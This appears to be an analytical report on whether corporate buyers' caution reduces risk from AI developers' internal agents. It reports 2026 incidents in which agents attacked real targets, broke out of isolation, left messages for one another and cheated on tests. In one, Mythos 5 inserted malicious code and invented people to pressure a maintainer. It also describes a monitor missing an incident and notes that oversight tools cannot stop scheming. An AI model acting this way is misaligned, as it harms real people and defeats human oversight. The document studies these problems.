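The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise in July, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In ten attempts, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm and shut down every run within about an hour of the first alert. It has since tightened control of internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

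### How much the incidents prove

All these agents were doing hacking exercises, often with safeguards removed, so some bad behaviour was likely. Willison called the attacks in the British test "entirely unsurprising" given its settings. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same exercise when run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A bank's claims agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way than the incidents might suggest.

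The rates also vary enormously between tests. The three incidents that Anthropic first reported involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In the British test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 attempts, about 21%, compared with one in 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The British researchers had deliberately opened internet access, and some of their instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. But Mythos 5 sometimes broke the rules even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the set-up can't fully explain its behaviour.

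In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. After a more thorough assessment, Anthropic placed more blame on the model, concluding that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger clues that the targets were real, the model usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

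In that assessment, Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model had reasoned that everything was simulated, and the monitor reached the same conclusion from reading that reasoning. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack. But if developers rely on AI to check tens of thousands of internal agents, a mistake shared by an agent and its monitor could go unnoticed.

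Some evidence is also encouraging. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. When the UK AISI measured cheating in its cybersecurity tests, every model sometimes cheated, but more capable models did not clearly cheat more. The institute thinks training methods substantially affect cheating, in which case developers can reduce it without making weaker models.

Pistillo and colleagues' claim that this year's incidents all originated in internal deployment is true only in a broad sense. Irregular built several of the tests, a government institute ran another, and most of the agents were taking tests rather than doing research for their developers. Many of these cases would not count as internal deployment under Kwon and Casper's definition, which separates deployment from development. The incidents support METR's broader point that a model can cause harm outside ordinary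 commercial use, but they are weaker evidence about the agents that write code and run experiments every day.

The causes also differed: OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, Anthropic's and Meta's were accidentally connected to the internet, and the British institute's had permission to go online. Only OpenAI's case shows that agents could defeat a developer's attempt to isolate them. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was a lack of monitoring (Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*).

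Disclosure was selective too. Irregular says it told the relevant developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research could examine, 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity that month. OpenAI described those events in its own report, but the outside investigation did not cover them.

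Developers might also disclose incidents because the incidents make their models look powerful. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins saw OpenAI's announcement more as publicity than as an admission (Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). The public record could therefore either understate or exaggerate how often agents misbehave. The record also can't be used to compare internal risk with misuse, because developers search their own records for internal incidents while criminals try to hide their attacks.

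### Adding up the sources

A simple formula shows how much the disagreement matters for buyers' caution. Divide the total risk of a catastrophe into sources and estimate what share each contributes. Then, for each source, estimate the fraction of its risk that caution removes:

reduction in total risk = sum over all sources of (source's share × fraction removed by caution)

In a hypothetical split, internal use accounts for 60% of catastrophic risk, misuse and open models for 25%, and enterprise deployment for 15%. If caution halves the risk from enterprise deployment and changes nothing else, total risk falls by 7.5% (15% × 50%), so a 2% chance of catastrophe becomes 1.85%. Reducing the risk from internal use by only 12.5% would have the same effect (60% × 12.5%).

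These shares are assumptions. Nobody has measured them, and the 2026 incidents can't be used to estimate them because none came close to a catastrophe. People who accept different arguments would choose very different numbers, as in the table below. Its last column gives the cut in internal risk that would match the benefit of halving enterprise risk.

| Assumed view | Internal use | Misuse and open models | Enterprise deployment | Fall in total risk if enterprise risk halves | Equivalent cut in internal risk |
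|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60% | 25% | 15% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Internal use dominates | 85% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Misuse dominates | 20% | 70% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Harm comes mainly from agents across the economy | 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% | impossible |

The last row is closest to the views of Kulveit, Hammond and colleagues. If they are right, banks' caution could matter a great deal, and even eliminating all internal risk would reduce total risk less than halving the risk from enterprise deployment. If Pistillo and colleagues are right about internal use, banks' caution will achieve very little unless it affects what developers do in-house.

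The shares also depend on how one classifies mixed cases. If a criminal steals an unreleased model and uses it in an attack, the risk could count as internal use or as misuse. Suppose such thefts make up 10 percentage points of the 60% in the example. Counting them as misuse would reduce the internal share to 50% and raise the equivalent cut in internal risk from 12.5% to 15%.

The fraction removed is as uncertain as the shares. A bank that halves its agents doesn't necessarily halve the risk from them, since the remaining half may include the agents that change important software. Caution could even increase the risk from another source, which would make that source's fraction negative. If banks' reluctance led a developer to keep a powerful model in-house and give its own researchers more computing power, internal risk might rise. In the example, a 12.5% increase in internal risk would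 cancel the benefit of halving the risk from enterprise deployment.

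## Indirect ways enterprise caution could lower the risk

Enterprise caution could make developers' own use of agents safer even if it doesn't reduce their revenue or change their models. Cautious customers pay for oversight tools that a developer can also use on its own agents. They can ask suppliers about their research, react to incidents in ways that worry investors, and add to pressure for new laws. Even small effects could be worthwhile if internal use is the main source of catastrophic risk.

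### Oversight tools that customers and developers share

OpenAI runs its staff's coding agents under controls that it also sells. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that employees must log in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT enterprise account, so their agents' activity appears in the same kind of compliance logs that business customers get. Administrators set rules that employees can't override, such as which websites an agent may contact. If security software flags something unusual, an AI agent reads the logs to find out what the employee asked for, what the coding agent did and which actions were approved, then reports to the security team.

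Customers probably helped to pay for these controls. OpenAI would have needed some record of its agents' actions anyway, but it had less need for a product that other companies' compliance departments could use. This is the best example of cautious customers' spending improving a developer's internal oversight, although OpenAI doesn't say that customer requests prompted the controls.

Auto-review, another tool in Codex, seems to owe more to OpenAI's own staff. A Codex agent normally works in a sandbox, where it can read and edit permitted files without asking. Before April 2026, a user had to approve most actions outside the sandbox, including routine network requests, or give the agent full access. With Auto-review, a second agent considers what the user wanted and what the proposed action would do, then approves or rejects the action. It explains any rejection so that the first agent can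 look for a safer way.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agents asked to take 720 of them outside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 requests and rejected seven. After the rejections, the agents found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. If each manual approval took 20 seconds, a person would have spent four hours reviewing all 720 requests, compared with one minute for the three.

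The team had seen the need for such a tool in OpenAI's own data. A sizeable minority of users at the company had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. The team also used OpenAI's internal traffic from March to check that Auto-review wouldn't interrupt people too often. Most of the company's usage of the Codex desktop app now goes through Auto-review. Customers got a tool that suited OpenAI's researchers, so customers' caution explains little of its development.

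There is better evidence that customers wanted auto mode, a similar feature of Anthropic's Claude Code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck 2026) describes its use at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Nuro's engineers hated approving every command, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip approvals altogether. An engineer, Kai Zhou, therefore began building a substitute that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, but he abandoned it when Anthropic released auto mode. The account shows how a company's caution can create a market for automated oversight, though it is marketing and doesn't show that Nuro's problem led Anthropic to build the feature.

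Nuro used the new oversight to give its agents more autonomy. One of Zhou's agents worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that individuals and small teams would get auto mode automatically. Administrators at companies on the Enterprise plan could review it before turning it on, so caution may only delay its use at those companies.

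### Whether better tools reduce the risk

Auto-review rejected 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for instance by deleting data irreversibly, and missed the other 9.7%. Suppose that people approving actions by hand would have missed 30%. With the same number of agents, the tool would cut missed actions by about two-thirds. If the developer also ran three times as many agents, nearly all of that gain would disappear. OpenAI's agent time per hour of human work rose by more than 80% between mid-August and November 2026, and at that pace it would triple in about half a year.

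The 30% is an assumption, and it may be too low. Vorwerck reports that auto mode caught more dangerous actions in Anthropic's tests than developers did when they approved commands by hand. People who see hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, so they may review each request more carefully if they get three rather than 720.

These tools also address only some of the dangers of internal use. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, because a model that hides its intentions can make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor. Scheming is central to the argument that internal use is the main source of catastrophic risk. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against it, because their agents don't train new models.

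The Codex controls that OpenAI describes cover the versions its staff run on their own computers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested in research infrastructure, so good logging on employees' laptops would not have stopped them. Customers don't have this kind of infrastructure, so they are unlikely to pay for tools to protect it.

A tool that works well for programmers may also have the wrong trade-offs for dangerous research. OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every proposed change to its own code, and says the reviewer has caught problems serious enough to block a launch. The team that trained the reviewer accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore noisy tools. That trade-off makes sense for ordinary software, but a developer might do better to accept many false alarms when checking changes to the training of a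 frontier model.

Some oversight tools that companies buy monitor people instead of agents. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a workplace monitoring product that Anthropic hoped would attract business customers before its stock market listing. Such a tool might help a developer catch an employee misusing an internal model, but it would do less to catch a misbehaving agent.

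### What supplier checks cover

Before a bank buys software, it usually sends the supplier a security questionnaire and asks for certificates from independent auditors. Financial firms in the European Union must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers their use of outside technology suppliers. These checks could in principle extend to a developer's research agents, but they mostly concern the service on sale.

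| Check | What it examines | Whether it reaches research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Whatever the buyer asks about, usually the service and the buyer's data | Only if the buyer asks |
| ISO 42001 certificate | How a company manages AI, within a scope the company defines | Only if the scope includes them |
| DORA's contract rules | The service a financial firm buys | Only where they could affect that service |
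| DORA's oversight of critical suppliers | Risks that a designated supplier poses to financial firms | Possibly, if the developer is designated |

ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI responsibly. To earn a certificate, a company must show an auditor that it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The standard applies to companies that use AI as well as those that sell it, so an audit could include research agents. But a certificate mainly shows that a company has a process for managing risk, and the company could follow that process and still accept a great deal of risk.

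Under DORA, if a bank relies on a supplier for a critical or important function, the contract must let the bank and its regulator inspect and audit the supplier. If the supplier is an AI developer whose research agent can change the software that runs the bank's claims assistant, the bank's auditors could reasonably ask who approves those changes. They would have much less reason to ask if the agent instead designed training experiments for a model due next year, because that work has no effect on the current service.

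European regulators can also supervise suppliers directly if many financial firms depend on them. The first list of such suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon is therefore buying from a supervised company, but the supervision covers Amazon's services, not Anthropic's laboratory.

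Buyers could ask more probing questions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of facts that developers should report about the models they use for research and other sensitive work. The list includes how long agents run without human direction, how the developer has tested its monitors, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It is meant for public documents and reports to regulators, but a bank could copy it into a questionnaire.

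A single bank supplies too little of a developer's revenue to insist on answers. A questionnaire shared by all large banks would be harder to ignore. But banks have more immediate concerns and may use their bargaining power to protect their own data, as in the dispute over data retention. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that banks fear their confidential knowledge could help train future competitors.

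Many banks would also struggle to demand precautions they lack themselves. A Wolters Kluwer study found that 72% of banks had no "kill switch" for stopping an AI model (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*).

### Nadella's advice to trust models less

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models as they treat powerful employees, who can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants the controls on what a model can access and do to be outside the model. He also wants companies to keep tamper-proof records, test whole systems continually and have an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model partway through a task. He writes that a supplier's assurances don't relieve the buyer of responsibility.

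This advice could make buyers less interested in how developers use agents internally. A bank that assumes any model may be compromised and builds its own defences is safer, but it has less reason to ask how the model's developer supervises its research, so the developer can carry on as before. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in this advice, because it sells security software and cloud services to companies that want to control other companies' models.

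Two of Nadella's demands would affect developers more directly. One, which he calls "non-negotiable", is that models' reasoning stay readable. Today's models usually write out their reasoning in words before acting, but a developer might be able to train a more capable model that reasons in numbers no person can read. If large customers refused to buy models without readable reasoning, developers would have a strong reason to keep it in the general models they also use in-house, and their in-house monitors depend on it. A developer could still train a separate, unreadable model for its own research, but that would cost more and make its own monitoring harder.

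This is probably the most promising way for a supplier check to improve internal safety, because the buyer's requirement would apply to the model itself. But its value is limited because, as Nadella acknowledges, what a model writes may not faithfully reflect its reasoning. Anthropic's monitors missed one of the 2026 incidents because they accepted the model's written statement that everything was simulated.

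The other demand is that companies tell those affected when an AI system fails, and share what went wrong and which controls failed. A customer could write this into a contract and extend it to a developer's research incidents as well as product failures. Nadella doesn't go that far, since his essay is about companies that deploy models. The essay drew responses from Elon Musk and from Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). It is too soon to tell whether it has led buyers to change their contracts.

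Nadella thinks no single model should verify its own work or control the evidence about whether it behaved properly. These principles would be demanding if developers applied them to their own research. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes most of the code and another Claude checks it for flaws. A customer that accepted Nadella's reasoning could ask Anthropic why it considers this safe.

### How customers reacted to the incidents

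The incidents of 2026 gave cautious buyers a reason to press developers. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, *OpenAI's security incident offers 3 lessons for banks* (Cao 2026, in *American Banker*) argued that bank executives should rethink some of their technology choices. After Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman 2026) urged banks to stay vigilant while adopting the technology.

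Banks responded mainly by protecting themselves. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes several large and mid-sized banks that set up internal teams to examine their agents. Some now separate agents from critical systems, block their access to passwords, limit how long agents can run and prepare to keep working if an agent has to be shut down. Mills (2026) also found the largest American banks preparing for worst cases in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*. These steps reduce the harm an agent can do inside a bank, but they don't require anything of OpenAI or Anthropic.

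One of Reuters' unnamed sources said the attack on Hugging Face made banks more hesitant to adopt the latest models. If that is right, the incident cost developers some sales. But Reuters doesn't report that any bank cancelled or renegotiated a contract, and the available revenue figures show no sign of a general retreat. OpenAI's enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter, when the attack took place. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, but other explanations are more likely, such as the dispute over data retention. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage with little or no notice, so a widespread boycott should have quickly affected its revenue.

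By November, all ten of the largest banks in the Fortune 500 were Anthropic customers, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Barclays was using Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day. The list of customers shows that the banks didn't leave, but not that the incidents had no effect, because the banks may have negotiated strict conditions or kept the newest models out of sensitive work.

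Both developers also paused some of their work within days of discovering the incidents, too quickly for lost sales to be the reason. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training. Concern about customers may have influenced these later changes, but so may embarrassment, legal risk and the company's fear of what its models might do.

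### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 filing about the dangers of its own use of Claude. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage about Claude's growing role in writing code and doing research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. This is close to the "misalignment cycle" that safety researchers describe. Because Anthropic disclosed the danger in the filing, shareholders can't say the company hid it.

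*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that safety incidents could damage its reputation and business, and that losing even one large customer could hurt its finances. The company attracts business customers partly by presenting itself as careful, so it has more to lose from an internal accident than a developer whose customers never expected it to be careful. But companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks these losses are.

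Investors didn't seem put off. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in its November listing, the largest in history, according to PYMNTS. That is well above what its filing implied, although it may include shares that the filing didn't count. Investors may have considered another incident unlikely or thought that customers would tolerate one.

Even well-informed investors have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose better monitoring would cost a developer $100 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. If such an incident would cost the company $4 billion in lost business, the monitoring would save $200 million a year on average and would be worth buying. But if an accident did $10 trillion of damage to the world, shareholders could lose no more than their investment. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the entire insurance industry might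 be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Each developer therefore bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. This weakens its incentive to take precautions on its own, but it gives careful developers a reason to want rules that bind their competitors.

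A powerful buyer can push a developer towards greater autonomy as well as less. Anthropic's most public conflict with a customer arose because the customer wanted fewer restrictions. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label, and a federal district court largely sided with it in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. The filing warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts.

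### Laws on internal use

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments. They must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, though they decide what to promise in it. A developer that promised to monitor its research agents and didn't could therefore be breaking the law.

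New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have similar aims to SB 53. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that all three require plans for managing the risks of internal use and reports on the safeguards and remaining risk. They recommend a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about models used in-house. A developer could therefore follow the rules and still not report how often its agents work unsupervised.

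It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on each side. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service" and in some cases to foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU. If an unreleased model in California wrote part of the software for a product on sale in Germany, a regulator might argue that the Act applied. But the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product goes on sale. A developer could claim that its research agents fall under either exemption, though that claim becomes weaker as the agents do more of the developer's ordinary business.

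### Whether buyers helped to produce these rules

Enterprise caution about agents can't have produced the first safety policies, because they predate it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces them to an idea METR introduced in 2023. Anthropic published the first one in September of that year, well over a year before it released Claude Code. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Automated AI research was already among the dangers these policies commonly covered.

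These safety policies have affected internal use. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI restricted its researchers' use of Astra after early signs that the model had reached this threshold. This link between safety policy and internal use is clearer than any link that begins with a customer.

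SB 53's origins are also well documented and don't depend on banks. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter one in 2024, and it drew on a report by experts Newsom had appointed. The law requires practices that developers had already adopted voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. A company that uses safety to attract cautious customers has a commercial reason to support rules that its rivals must also follow, but the founders' beliefs about the dangers of AI would explain the endorsement just as well.

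Outside evaluators get access mainly through agreements between developers and safety organisations. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators with this kind of access can examine the research agents that questionnaires and certificates usually miss, but only if the developer consents.

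Cautious buyers could still strengthen these arrangements. A bank can't inspect a developer's training systems itself, but it could refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't let independent evaluators inspect them. That would give the developer a commercial reason to keep inviting evaluators even after an embarrassing report. There is no evidence yet that banks have made this a condition of buying.

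### When visible safety creates unwarranted trust

Enterprise caution could also increase internal risk by encouraging developers to look safe. A developer that wants to sell to banks will invest in certificates, audit logs and approval settings. Legislators, journalists and the banks may then assume that it is equally careful with its research agents and put less pressure on it.

A certificate for a product may be poor evidence of how carefully a developer supervises its research agents. Careless developers have nearly as much reason to get the certificate as careful ones, since their customers demand it too. Suppose half of all developers supervise their research agents carefully, and 95% of the careful developers and 90% of the careless ones have the certificate. Learning that a developer is certified then raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 51%. If an outside test of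 research agents passed 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones, a pass would raise the chance to 75%.

Published results of oversight tools can mislead in a similar way. Auto-review caught 99.3% of invented attacks in which hostile text tried to make an agent leak secrets or run malicious code. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the tool as a guarantee of security, but a reader might still conclude that OpenAI has its own agents under control. Buyers seem likely to make this mistake, since most firms in the British survey relied mainly on suppliers' assurances.

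So far, there is little sign that such trust has replaced scrutiny. California passed SB 53 eight months after Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certification, so legislators evidently still saw a need for rules on internal use. Anthropic also tells investors in its filing that misaligned models could undermine its research. A bank that reads only the certificate may trust the company too much, but it could correct that impression with public information.
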